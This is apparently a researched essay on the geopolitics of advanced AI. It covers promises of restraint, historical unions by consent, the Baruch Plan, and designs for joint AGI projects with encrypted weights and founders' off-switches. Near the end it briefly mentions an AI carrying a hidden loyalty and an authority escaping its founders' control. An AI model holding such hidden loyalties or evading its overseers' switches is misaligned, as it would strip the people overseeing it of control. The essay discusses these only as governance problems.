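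AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they intend their systems to behave. The United States has already pledged in the United Nations Charter to respect sovereignty. Delaney suggests a stricter rule, under which an AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build another AI without the same rule. The government could also require audits when anyone removed the rule, and limit access to models without it. Special chips might eventually enforce such limits, though in 2025 their designers thought development could take several years.

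Institutional changes could make a sudden attack harder to order. The president could appoint people with a record of respecting sovereignty to the posts that oversee secret weapons. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects through Special Access Programs, and the Secretary of Defense can limit knowledge of some of them to a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest forbidding this extra secrecy for weapons developed with AI.

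Congress could also insist on being consulted before a first strike. American presidents ordered attacks on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its approval, and their administrations maintained that they did not need it. A new law would have to be worded carefully to cover AI-controlled weapons. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

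### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative devices, all far outside current national security policy. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait and attack the next day. It might instead keep many of its AI chips indefinitely in a country it did not control, and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. With powerful enough AI, the United States might recapture them, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.

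The second device, an active shield, is a weapon that physically cannot start a war. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1986. For example, an interceptor might unlock only after it detects an enemy attack. But its owner would want to be able to fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy would want to hide a real attack to keep it locked. Limiting where a weapon works is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. But a nuclear missile that switched itself off over enemy territory would be useless for retaliation, so this limit suits defensive weapons better. Active shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, or rivals would still worry about the other weapons.

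Automatic degradation, the third device, would punish a first strike without anyone having to decide to. A switch might cut power to important American military data centres as soon as sensors detected an American attack. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a rough precedent. After a complaint, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A physical switch would not need other countries' cooperation, but a false alarm could disable American defences just when they were needed.

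| Measure | Who could verify it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | Nobody, beyond hearing the words | Any later president |
| Sovereignty in a model specification | Anyone can read a published text, but only testers with access to the AI can see whether it obeys | The developer, or anyone who has the weights |
| Limits built into chips | Inspectors who can examine the chips and look for others | The owner, by tampering or by making ordinary chips |
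| Appointments | Anyone who knows the officials' records | The president, by dismissing them |
| Openness about secret weapons | A few members of Congress, whom rivals would have to trust | The Pentagon, or Congress if the rule is a law |
| A law on first strikes | Anyone can read it | Congress, or a president who claims that it does not apply |
| Escrow | The holder, and any rivals it admits | The United States, by force, or a holder that gives in |
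| Active shields | Inspectors who can examine the weapons and look for others | The owner, by deceiving them or building ordinary weapons |
| Automatic degradation | Inspectors who can test the switch and its sensors | The owner, by bypassing it or building replacements |

Outsiders can most easily check public texts and appointments, but the United States could reverse these on its own. The physical devices would be harder to undo, but only if rivals could inspect American weapons and data centres far more closely than any government now allows. Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures. That would help if each made an attack slower or more conspicuous, but less so if one determined president could cancel them all.

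### Promises by both sides

Under Mazarr's plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would make this its official doctrine. It would also use new AI capabilities sparingly, so that others did not think it meant to subjugate them. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The promises would be a basis for further steps, such as cooperating to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

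A mutual pledge of restraint requires the two states to keep their promises at different times. The weaker state has to refrain from attacking while it still can, and the stronger one has to refrain from domination later, when nobody may be able to punish it. The pledge therefore does not solve the commitment problem if the stronger state gains its advantage all at once.

If new capabilities arrive gradually, as Mazarr expects, the leader could show restraint with each one, and rivals could respond to a breach before the next appeared. In the earlier example, the gain of 50 might come in ten steps of 5. A penalty of 10 would then deter a breach at each step, as long as rivals could still impose it at the last one. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts also expect gradual competition and do not currently see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

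In American foreign policy, restraint also means a strategy of fewer wars and military commitments abroad. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, argues that this strategy suits the age of AI. The United States would invest at home and rely more on trade and diplomacy. It would worry about a gap in AI only if the gap became large enough to undermine its security. Lonergan and Jensen do not consider China's pursuit of AI dominance an existential threat.

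A government that followed this advice would not have promised anything about how it would use a decisive advantage. But it would be less afraid of China catching up, and that fear might drive a leading power to use its advantage before it disappeared. Lonergan and Jensen also point out that the overseas raids and threats of land grabs in the first year of Donald Trump's second term were at odds with restraint. Rivals would also consider such conduct when judging whether a promise of restraint was credible.

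### Whether doubt reassures or alarms

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to demonstrate to a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Doing so might require technical breakthroughs as well as great political effort. They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure of American capabilities and intentions.

A rival might see a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then gain it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. As before, the rival would put its risk of subordination at 12.5 per cent. If war would do it 20 units of harm and subordination 100, it would attack only if the risk were above 20 per cent, so it would wait. If it could instead stop the American project with a cyberattack that did it only 10 units of harm, it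 would attack at any risk above 10 per cent. To prevent this, the United States would have to lower the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse from 50 per cent to 40. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, that estimate would have to fall to 10 per cent.

A promise of restraint can also make war more likely if it leads rivals to think the leading power is close to a decisive advantage. Special rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest to rivals that such weapons were close. If the rules lowered a rival's estimate of the chance that the United States would abuse a decisive advantage from 50 to 40 per cent, but raised its estimate of the chance that the United States was on track to gain one from 50 to 80 per cent, the overall risk would rise from 12.5 to 16 per cent. Patell and Guest recognise this danger but think the benefits probably outweigh it, because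 the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

Some historical evidence supports the view that doubt reassures other states. Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* examines how established powers responded to the rise of Germany (in the late nineteenth century and again between the world wars), the United States (around 1900) and the Soviet Union (at the start of the Cold War). Their leaders tended to put off dealing with distant threats and to benefit from cooperation in the meantime. Takshashila's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a summary of the argument, adds that established powers become more competitive once a rising state starts to act assertively.

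Research on weapons programmes points the other way. Monteiro, who built the model of hidden weapons programmes with Alexandre Debs, argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that preventive war results from doubt about whether a rival is arming.

The two findings concern different kinds of uncertainty. A state that is unsure whether a danger will ever arrive has reason to wait if it expects to learn more while it can still act, but it loses that reason if it is unsure whether it would notice the danger in time. The governments Edelstein studied could watch armies and economies grow over many years, but a government watching a closed laboratory might see very little before the laboratory succeeded. AI Frontiers warns that such a government could also mistake ordinary activity for a threat.

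Haynes and Yoder, in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, find that uncertainty can encourage honest behaviour when neither state knows what the other would regard as cooperation. That seems unlikely to help much here, because every government knows that its rivals want to survive.

Restraint therefore has the best chance when rivals can see the leader's progress clearly but doubt that dominance is possible or that the leader wants it. These conditions may not last, because evidence that a project was nearing success would convince rivals that dominance is possible. They would then have to rely mostly on the leader's promise for reassurance.

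Limited pressure might help rivals judge a leader's intentions before that point. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* shows that a declining state can make a rising state's cooperation more informative by containing it mildly, because an aggressive state then gains less by pretending to be friendly. Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There* argues that limited conflict can help states build trust and avoid a larger war. A leader in AI might apply this by leaving some of its data centres or supply chains within its rivals' reach. The rivals could then punish a small breach without starting a war, but only until the leader could do without what it had exposed.

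## How states have united by consent

A leading power that promises restraint can later break that promise. States that put their armed forces under a common authority would not have to rely on each other's promises, but they would have to trust the authority. A few sovereign states have given up the final say over war and peace without a conqueror forcing them to, and most of these were small neighbouring states that feared a larger one.

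### A bargain against a threat

In a 1964 book on federalism, the political scientist William Riker called federation the main alternative to empire for bringing a large area under one government. He saw it as a bargain between politicians. Those who offer it want to control more territory, usually to meet a threat or prepare for aggression of their own, but would rather not conquer it. Those who accept give up some independence in return for protection or a share of the gains.

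Riker later made the claim stricter. According to a summary of his chapter in the *Handbook of Political Science*, he held that every successful federation begins with a serious threat, or a serious opportunity for aggression, that only a bigger government could deal with. If so, a federation should break up only when no serious threat remains. The summary's writer objects that this tests the theory in only one direction, and that Riker also needed to ask how often threatened states fail to federate.

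States very often fail to unite, because an alliance usually protects them while requiring them to give up less. Parent (2011), in *Uniting States*, calls unions the balancing coalitions of last resort. The threat behind them has to be "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared", in the words of Schwartz's *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (2019). A mild threat produces only an alliance, and an overwhelming one leaves no time to unite. In June 1940, with German troops already in Paris, the British government offered France a complete union, and the French cabinet turned it down. States will wait for a threat to pass if it looks temporary, and if it falls mainly on one state, the others will leave that state to fight.

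Parent's main cases are the United States, Switzerland, the union of Sweden and Norway, and Gran Colombia, which joined what are now Colombia, Venezuela, Ecuador and Panama. Only the first two survive. Gran Colombia broke up around 1830, a few years after Spain lost its war to keep the region, much as Riker would have predicted. Norway's consent is doubtful, since it accepted the union in 1814 after a short war with Sweden.

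Schwartz argues that Parent left out valid cases, including the United Arab Republic of Egypt and Syria, and that domestic politics can also cause a union. In 1958 Syrian officers who feared a communist takeover at home asked Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to unite the two countries. He insisted on a full merger, and other Syrian officers ended it with a coup three years later. East Germany joined West Germany in 1990, when the Soviet threat was receding. States can evidently unite for reasons other than a shared enemy. But the Syrians were escaping their rivals at home, and the Germans were reuniting one nation, so neither case helps much in predicting what would make the United States and China unite.

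### The American and Swiss unions

The thirteen American states were already allies when they drafted their constitution in 1787. Their Congress could not levy taxes, Britain still held forts on their territory, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to their trade. The constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among those states that ratified. Rhode Island did not ratify until May 1790, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Staying out could mean losing trade with the other states, so even this union was not entirely voluntary.

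The new American government had little power to coerce anyone. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes a union with a very small standing army, and state militias held most of the military power. A state could therefore join without becoming defenceless. But the constitution had no provision on whether a state could leave, and the states kept the means to fight over secession.

By 1860 the free states had far outgrown the slave states, and Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without winning a single slave state. He promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed. Eleven states seceded anyway, largely because their leaders did not trust a government they might never control again. The seceding states faced the same commitment problem as Fearon's declining state, but inside a union. The states had formed that union by consent, but the North preserved it only by conquering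 the South in a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

Switzerland fought a civil war just before it became a federal state. For centuries the Swiss cantons had been allies with their own armies. In 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a separate league because they feared that the liberal majority would centralise the country. The majority's army defeated them in November 1847, in less than a month and with about a hundred deaths. Most of the defeated cantons voted against the constitution of 1848, but it applied to them anyway. It gave them some protection, because each full canton received two seats in the upper house, whatever its population. Neighbouring monarchies disliked the new state, but revolutions at home kept them from intervening.

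In both countries a minority expected its opponents to take permanent control of the common government. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* describes the two dilemmas of federalism behind such fears. A strong central government may dominate the members, but a weak one lets them enjoy the benefits of union without contributing, until the union falls apart. Measures that ease one problem make the other worse.

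### Europe without a common army

The members of the European Union have integrated further than any other group of former enemies has without a war of unification. They share a trade policy, a court and a large body of law, and most share a currency. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, reports that supporters of global integration see the EU as a model, because governments that would have refused to join a European state have accepted institutions that slowly reduce their sovereignty.

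The EU's member states have not handed over command of their armed forces. Craig points out that the EU could not stop Britain from taking part in the Iraq war while it was a member. The EU also let Britain leave peacefully in 2020, after years of negotiation. A union that members can leave so easily is safer to join than one that would fight to keep them, but it cannot guarantee that its members will never arm against each other.

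Six European states signed a treaty in 1952, during the Korean War, to form a common army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. By then Stalin was dead and the fighting in Korea had stopped. The United States was also protecting Western Europe, so governments there had an easier alternative to union. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU has lent its members money to buy weapons, but national governments still command the troops. Estonia has much more to fear from Russia than Portugal does, so the threat fails Parent's test of symmetry.

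### A union with no outside enemy

A world union would have no state outside it to fear. If Riker and Parent are right, the last step to a world union would therefore lack the strongest known motive for uniting.

The outside threat that helps hold a union together would weaken well before every state had joined. Suppose ten equally strong states begin to unite. When five have joined, they face five others and have good reason to stay together. When nine have joined, they face only one, and some members may wonder why they gave up their independence. The tenth state, meanwhile, faces a power nine times its size. Its rulers might join, but they might also see the union as a threat, as the ancient Chinese states saw Qin, and turn to any weapon that could keep it away, even though its members united by consent.

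A shared technological danger might take the place of an enemy. Nuclear war is a serious enough threat, and it will remain possible as long as states have the weapons. But a nuclear bomb protects the state that owns it while endangering everyone else. Deterrence also makes the danger easier to live with. In a draft of an article on the world state, Wendt cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka's point that states which can retaliate are less desperate than unprotected individuals. Such states may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

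A danger that nobody could use as a weapon, such as an approaching asteroid, would be more like a common enemy. Even then, each state would want the others to pay for the defence. Craig finds this problem with climate change, which harms most countries but which powerful states would rather others solved.

### The League, the United Nations and the world federalists

Even after a world war, states did not give the League of Nations or the United Nations control of their armies. The League's council generally needed unanimity to act, and it had no troops. When the League condemned Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1933, Japan left the League. To improve on this, the United Nations Charter committed members to provide forces to the Security Council under special agreements, but they never concluded any. Each of the five permanent members can veto action against itself, so the system can sometimes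 restrain a small state but not the great powers whose wars would do the most harm.

After Hiroshima, a movement of world federalists demanded a real world government. Its supporters included Albert Einstein, the columnist Dorothy Thompson and Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago. Craig writes that they were moved less by idealism than by the belief that only a world state could prevent a third world war. As late as 1950, a Senate subcommittee was considering motions to make world federalism American policy.

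The movement faded as the Cold War set in. Craig dates its decline to the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946, the most serious attempt so far to place a decisive weapon under international control. Around 1960 Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two leading American realists who were usually impatient with utopian schemes, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could say how the United States and the Soviet Union would agree to one.

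### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with Stalin's agreement. To prepare the American position, the State Department asked a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan. Their report, named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, started from the premise that inspectors alone could not stop states from diverting uranium into bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else operating such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever reason they gave.

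The experts also planned for the agreement's possible collapse. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the authority would have spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance". After a collapse, each side would seize the plants on its own soil, and none would start far ahead of the others.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift and certain punishment for violators and said that no state could use its veto to protect them. The authority would have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only after the control system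 was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Most of the public argument was about the veto, which mattered less than it seemed. Acheson and others pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved. The order of the steps mattered much more, because Baruch wanted the authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks. The survey formally applied to every country, but the Soviet Union had more to lose from it because the West knew little about Soviet resources and scientific progress.

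Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its ores. The United States was asking for information on both before it decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could have stopped after the early stages and lost very little.

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that the Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

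### Who would disarm first

Stalin had probably decided long before the vote. His own bomb programme was under way before the talks began, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. The cables he exchanged with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show that both men took care over the Soviet position at the United Nations. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The proposal answered the American charge that the Soviet Union opposed all inspection, so his approval does not necessarily mean that he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

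Many American officials were no keener. Their army was shrinking fast while Soviet troops remained in central Europe. According to OSTI's *International control*, a history by the US Department of Energy, the United States would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Officials also expected, wrongly, to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. A government that expects its lead to last has little reason to trade it away, and may have lost it by the time it learns otherwise.

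Craig goes further and says that the people who drew up the plan quietly intended it to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe list a similar view of Baruch among several others, one of which is that he wanted to limit the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union cheated. They find every sign that the experts behind the original report believed it could work. They think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, and that better diplomacy would not have saved it.

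A simple calculation shows why both sides could refuse a deal that might have benefited them. Suppose the Soviet Union would lose 10 by opening its territory and later gain 30 if the United States scrapped its bombs. The Soviets should then accept Baruch's order of steps only if they see more than a one-in-three chance that the Americans will scrap them. Suppose the United States would lose 40 by scrapping its bombs and gain 50 from knowing that nobody else was building any. The Americans should then accept Gromyko's order only if they are more than 80 per cent sure that the Soviet Union will keep its word. Neither government trusted the other nearly that much.

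Smaller steps would have helped, since each side would have risked less at a time. An earlier plan by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, began with open access to basic research, then added inspections, and ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. But some steps are hard to divide. Once a country has shown inspectors where its secret plants are, it cannot take that information back. And even after equal disarmament, the United States would have been able to rearm first, because its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb.

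Balanced plants were the best answer to this problem, but Baruch himself described a weakness in the idea. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The other countries would have had to notice the seizure at once and then choose between war and a race to rearm.

In any such plan, the leading state must give up its lead, and the states behind must let the leading state search for hidden programmes before it does. Any plan to share control of advanced AI would face the same difficulty.

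### Whether a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that states will eventually unite whether or not anybody intends it. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and guesses that it will take one or two centuries to form. It would not need a single army or ruler. Countries could keep their own troops as long as a common procedure could command them and its decisions were binding. Wendt thinks the EU is close to meeting this standard for its own region, which seems generous because national governments still command Europe's soldiers.

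The argument rests on two pressures. People and groups want others to recognise them as having rights, and they struggle for that recognition when others refuse it. Meanwhile, competition between states makes weapons more destructive, which makes it harder to tolerate a world where such struggles can end in war.

Wendt describes a path that begins with states recognising no limits on what they may do to each other. They then come to respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, and later they settle disputes peacefully. Peaceful states are still exposed to an occasional aggressor, so they promise to defend each other. A state can withdraw such a promise, so they finally make it enforceable. The world may slip back at any point, but Wendt thinks only the last arrangement is stable.

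Fear alone would not bring states that far. Thomas Hobbes argued that people should obey a government because life without one is so dangerous. His argument explains why people should obey an existing government better than it explains how they could create one, because until a government exists, nobody can trust the others to disarm. Wendt therefore relies on states coming to see one another as members of one group, as citizens of a country do. Without an outside enemy, the group would define itself against its own violent past, much as modern Germany defines itself partly against the Nazi state.

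Great powers are the hardest to unite by consent, because they can already protect themselves and do much as they like. Wendt expects their position to erode as destructive weapons spread to weaker states and as middle powers federate into new great powers. They would then prefer binding law to facing a growing number of threats. But they might instead attack before the weapons spread, as earlier powers considered doing and sometimes did.

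Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, argues against Wendt that a world state is possible but not inevitable, because people remain free to choose otherwise. The objection has particular force because Wendt is best known for arguing that international anarchy is what states make of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls Wendt something of an outlier and says that practically nobody in the debate favours a coercive, centralised world government.

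Like Bostrom, Wendt appeals to the long growth in the size of political units. He cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has fewer than 200 today. But he acknowledges that much of this consolidation happened through conquest, so the figures are little evidence of union by consent.

Even if Wendt is right that a world state will eventually form, states could fight terrible wars before it does. He suggests that the painful memory of a regional nuclear war might help push states to unite. He also warns that people who believe a world state is inevitable could use that belief to justify war against those who resist it. The arms competition that is supposed to drive states to unite could also lead to a nuclear war large enough to leave no states capable of uniting.

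### Mutual restraint without a supreme power

The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that states can no longer protect themselves from modern weapons. Artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and rule larger territories. Nuclear missiles can now destroy a whole country in one blow, so by the same logic security has to be organized across the whole planet. But Deudney thinks states may not act on this until after a nuclear war.

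Deudney also sees an alternative to both a world without any common authority and a world with a master. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), his article on the American union between 1787 and 1861, he calls it "negarchy". Its members bind one another so that none can dominate, and they limit the central authority so that it cannot become despotic. In his view, a people is secure only if it is safe from both foreign armies and tyranny at home.

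His later book *Bounding Power* applies the idea to the world. As Craig describes it, Deudney wants a small, decentralised world republic whose main purpose is to prevent nuclear war. This is partly a reply to Immanuel Kant, who feared the same inescapable tyranny as Bostrom. Deudney answers that governments often use foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes and repression, and that a world republic would face no such threats. The lack of an enemy makes a world union so hard to form, but it might also make one safer to live under. Its rulers could still justify such measures by citing rebels or the weapons that the republic existed to control.

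Negarchy would be easier to join than a centralised state, because states would not have to give up their defences first. But if members could still resist the centre by force, the union would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The American version lasted 74 years before its members went to war with each other. They fought with rifles and cannon, and the members of a future union could have far more destructive weapons.

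## Whether a treaty or a joint AI project could create a singleton by consent

States could form a singleton without first agreeing to give up their armies. They might agree only to build the most advanced AI together. If that AI became superintelligent, whoever controlled it might be able to overrule them all.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a joint AI project could create a singleton. The board of the first project to build AGI would decide what the AI obeys. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might disarm every army, perhaps without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a competitor. If a single country ran the project, other governments could try to restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be harder to restrain because it would start out stronger and leave fewer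 adversaries outside. Forethought still prefers a joint project to one run by a single country, because the members could oppose any one of them that turned authoritarian.

### Four designs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers unification by treaty in a world where several powers already have superintelligent AI. All of them could gain from a treaty, but a state that cheated might gain so much that it no longer cared how the others responded. Bostrom therefore suggests an independent agency strong enough to enforce the treaty on its signatories, who would all oversee the agency's design. He accepts that such an agency would in effect be a singleton.

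Bostrom proposes no voting rule or division of the gains, so the parties would have to bargain over both. If two people can have a dollar only by agreeing how to split it, and each insists on sixty cents, neither gets anything. AI negotiators might be able to bind themselves irrevocably, and the first to do so could demand 99 per cent of the gains. If the others had also bound themselves to refuse unfair offers, there would be no deal and possibly a war.

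*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that, before anyone has built AGI, states allow only one facility in the world to develop advanced AI. It would be heavily guarded, cut off from the internet and perhaps located in a neutral country such as Singapore. The United States and China might found it with a group of supporters, and every other state could join. Members would forbid large training runs at home, refuse to sell advanced chips to states that stayed out, and share the benefits equitably. For security, only some members might take part in the most advanced research. States with scientists inside the facility would know much more about the AI than the rest, however formal votes were allocated.

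Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI, put half the computers in the United States and half in other founding countries, and divide profits according to investment.

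The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. All countries that obeyed the project's limits on AI would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23. Companies could invest but not vote. A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

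The United States might be able to meet the first of these conditions alone. If the founders were the only investors so far, and only their votes counted, it would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 per cent. Only the second condition, the consent of five other founders, would then restrain it. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that condition out and treats amendments as major decisions, so the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself. Forethought expects many of the draft's details to be wrong, and this one would be easy to correct.

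Another proposal, a multi-sovereign one, would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few remote sites under an international organisation. Any state could join. A strong executive would make quick decisions at first, as the High Authority did for Western Europe's coal and steel industries in the 1950s. Each country's quota of computing power would depend partly on its population and needs. Members would hold remote switches, and roughly 30 per cent of them acting together could shut the computers down. A powerful state could also destroy the sites with missiles as a last resort.

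| Design | Who could still stop the common authority | Would it be a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's treaty | Nobody, if the enforcement agency works as intended | Yes |
| MAGIC | The host country, or members willing to attack the facility | Only if its AI made it stronger than its members |
| Intelsat for AGI | The founders, while their switches work | Possibly, and mainly under American control |
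| Multi-sovereign pool | About 30 per cent of the members, or one state with missiles | Not while those checks work |

A joint AI project doesn't have to become a world government. Bostrom imagines states building superintelligence together and then choosing to stay independent. They could make that choice only if they still controlled the project by then.

### From signature to enforcement

Under Forethought's design, the United States would have to join first, although as the leader it needs partners least. Forethought thinks the country would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also press it to join by refusing to sell it chipmaking machines or by threatening to supply China instead. Forethought adds that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States went ahead alone. Negotiations for a union by consent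 might therefore involve the same threats as sabotage deterrence.

#### Holdouts

Forethought does not include China as a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse, but China could join later. To make Chinese membership more likely, Forethought also leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking. If China stayed outside but stopped training the most advanced models, giving up its own attempt to build AGI, it would count as a country in good standing. Such countries would share 10 per cent of the project, with half divided equally and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so if every country qualified, it would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project.

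China would also receive cheap access to some of the AI and a promise that members would not use it to violate other countries' sovereignty. If China refused, members would exclude it from all AI-related trade. Forethought recognises that outsiders who expect the project to become a world government are more likely to steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. The promise to respect sovereignty is meant to reassure them, but it has the same weakness as any promise of restraint by a single leading power.

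#### Secret projects

The treaty would ban members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Inspectors could check this fairly easily while powerful AI needed enormous data centres. But if better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, then after four years a secret laboratory could match a model trained at the limit with about an eightieth of the computing. The project could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have many more computers to watch.

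Hausenloy and colleagues argue that MAGIC could protect its research, noting that the United States kept the nature of its wartime atomic bomb project secret even though 130,000 people worked on it. The same example suggests that a determined state could hide a rival project. But Soviet spies had penetrated the American project, so the example is weak evidence for either claim.

Better technology might not be enough to verify that parties are keeping an agreement. Bostrom suggests using reliable lie detectors on senior officials, but he also describes how a leader might defeat them. The leader could order subordinates to cheat and to hide it from everyone, including the leader, and then erase his or her own memory of the order.

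#### Seizing the shared system

The United States would be the member most able to seize the AI, because half of the computers would be on its soil. Forethought's proposal would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. This protects a stored copy better than a working one, because the founders must unlock the model to use it. Under the Baruch Plan, a country that seized an atomic plant would still have needed months to build a bomb, whereas a seized AI would already be running.

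The founders would therefore also have switches to shut down the data centres. If any founder could use its switch alone, and each had a 2 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake or as blackmail, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17 per cent

a year. If three founders had to act together, and their errors were independent, the chance would fall below one in a thousand. But a country that planned to seize the system would then need to win over or disable only six of the other eight founders, instead of all of them.

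#### When the authority can coerce its founders

Off switches work only while the project depends on computers that the founders can reach. The project might later copy its AI to other sites, build its own chip factories or develop weapons that remain useful after the AI is switched off. Missiles in the multi-sovereign scheme also give members only temporary protection, because an authority that could defend its data centres against outsiders could also defend them against its members.

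Each founder must decide before that point whether to let the project continue. Suppose a founder would lose 20 by shutting it down and 100 by becoming subject to an authority it could no longer influence. It will shut the project down if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of losing its influence. Now suppose six of the nine founders will certainly form a permanent ruling group, but nobody knows which six. Each founder has a one-in-three chance of being left out, so each would rather shut the project down, although most of them would have been in the ruling group.

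The same fear of subordination that makes rivals attack a would-be conqueror could lead the founders to sabotage or go to war with their own partners. A founder in North America or Europe might trust its partners enough to put the risk well below 20 per cent, but the United States, China and Russia would probably not trust each other that much.

Forethought plans to reduce this fear by making the first arrangement temporary, as Intelsat's was. In 1964 the United States had 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent, but important decisions also needed some allied support. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the members renegotiated from 1969, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

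But the United States needed its partners as much in 1973 as it had in 1964, because the satellites were of little use without ground stations in other countries. The AGI project would negotiate its permanent arrangements up to five years after building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then the country with the most control might not need anyone's cooperation. If so, the other founders would have to rely on a promise to share power that they could no longer enforce.

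Bostrom's agency might avoid this problem if the parties could design it to stay loyal to all of them. They would need to give an AI lasting values and check that nobody had inserted a hidden loyalty. Developers can't yet do either reliably, but if the parties could do both, they would have much less to fear from one another.

### Whether abundance makes sharing easy

In a 2018 talk, Eric Drexler gave a more hopeful reason to expect agreement. He argued that AI could create so much wealth that almost everyone could have far more than they have now, which would make fighting over it foolish. He called this future "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off is called a Pareto improvement.

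The argument depends on extra wealth mattering less to people who already have a lot. Suppose two powers each have wealth of 1, and each values every tenfold increase in wealth equally, as one step up. AI is about to raise their total wealth from 2 to 2,000. If they share it equally, each gets 1,000, or three steps up. If they fight, the winner gets 2,000, or only 3.3 steps up, and the loser is left with 0.1, or one step down. A power would gain by fighting only if its chance of winning was above 93 per cent. If the total had stayed at 2, a chance above 77 per cent would have been enough.

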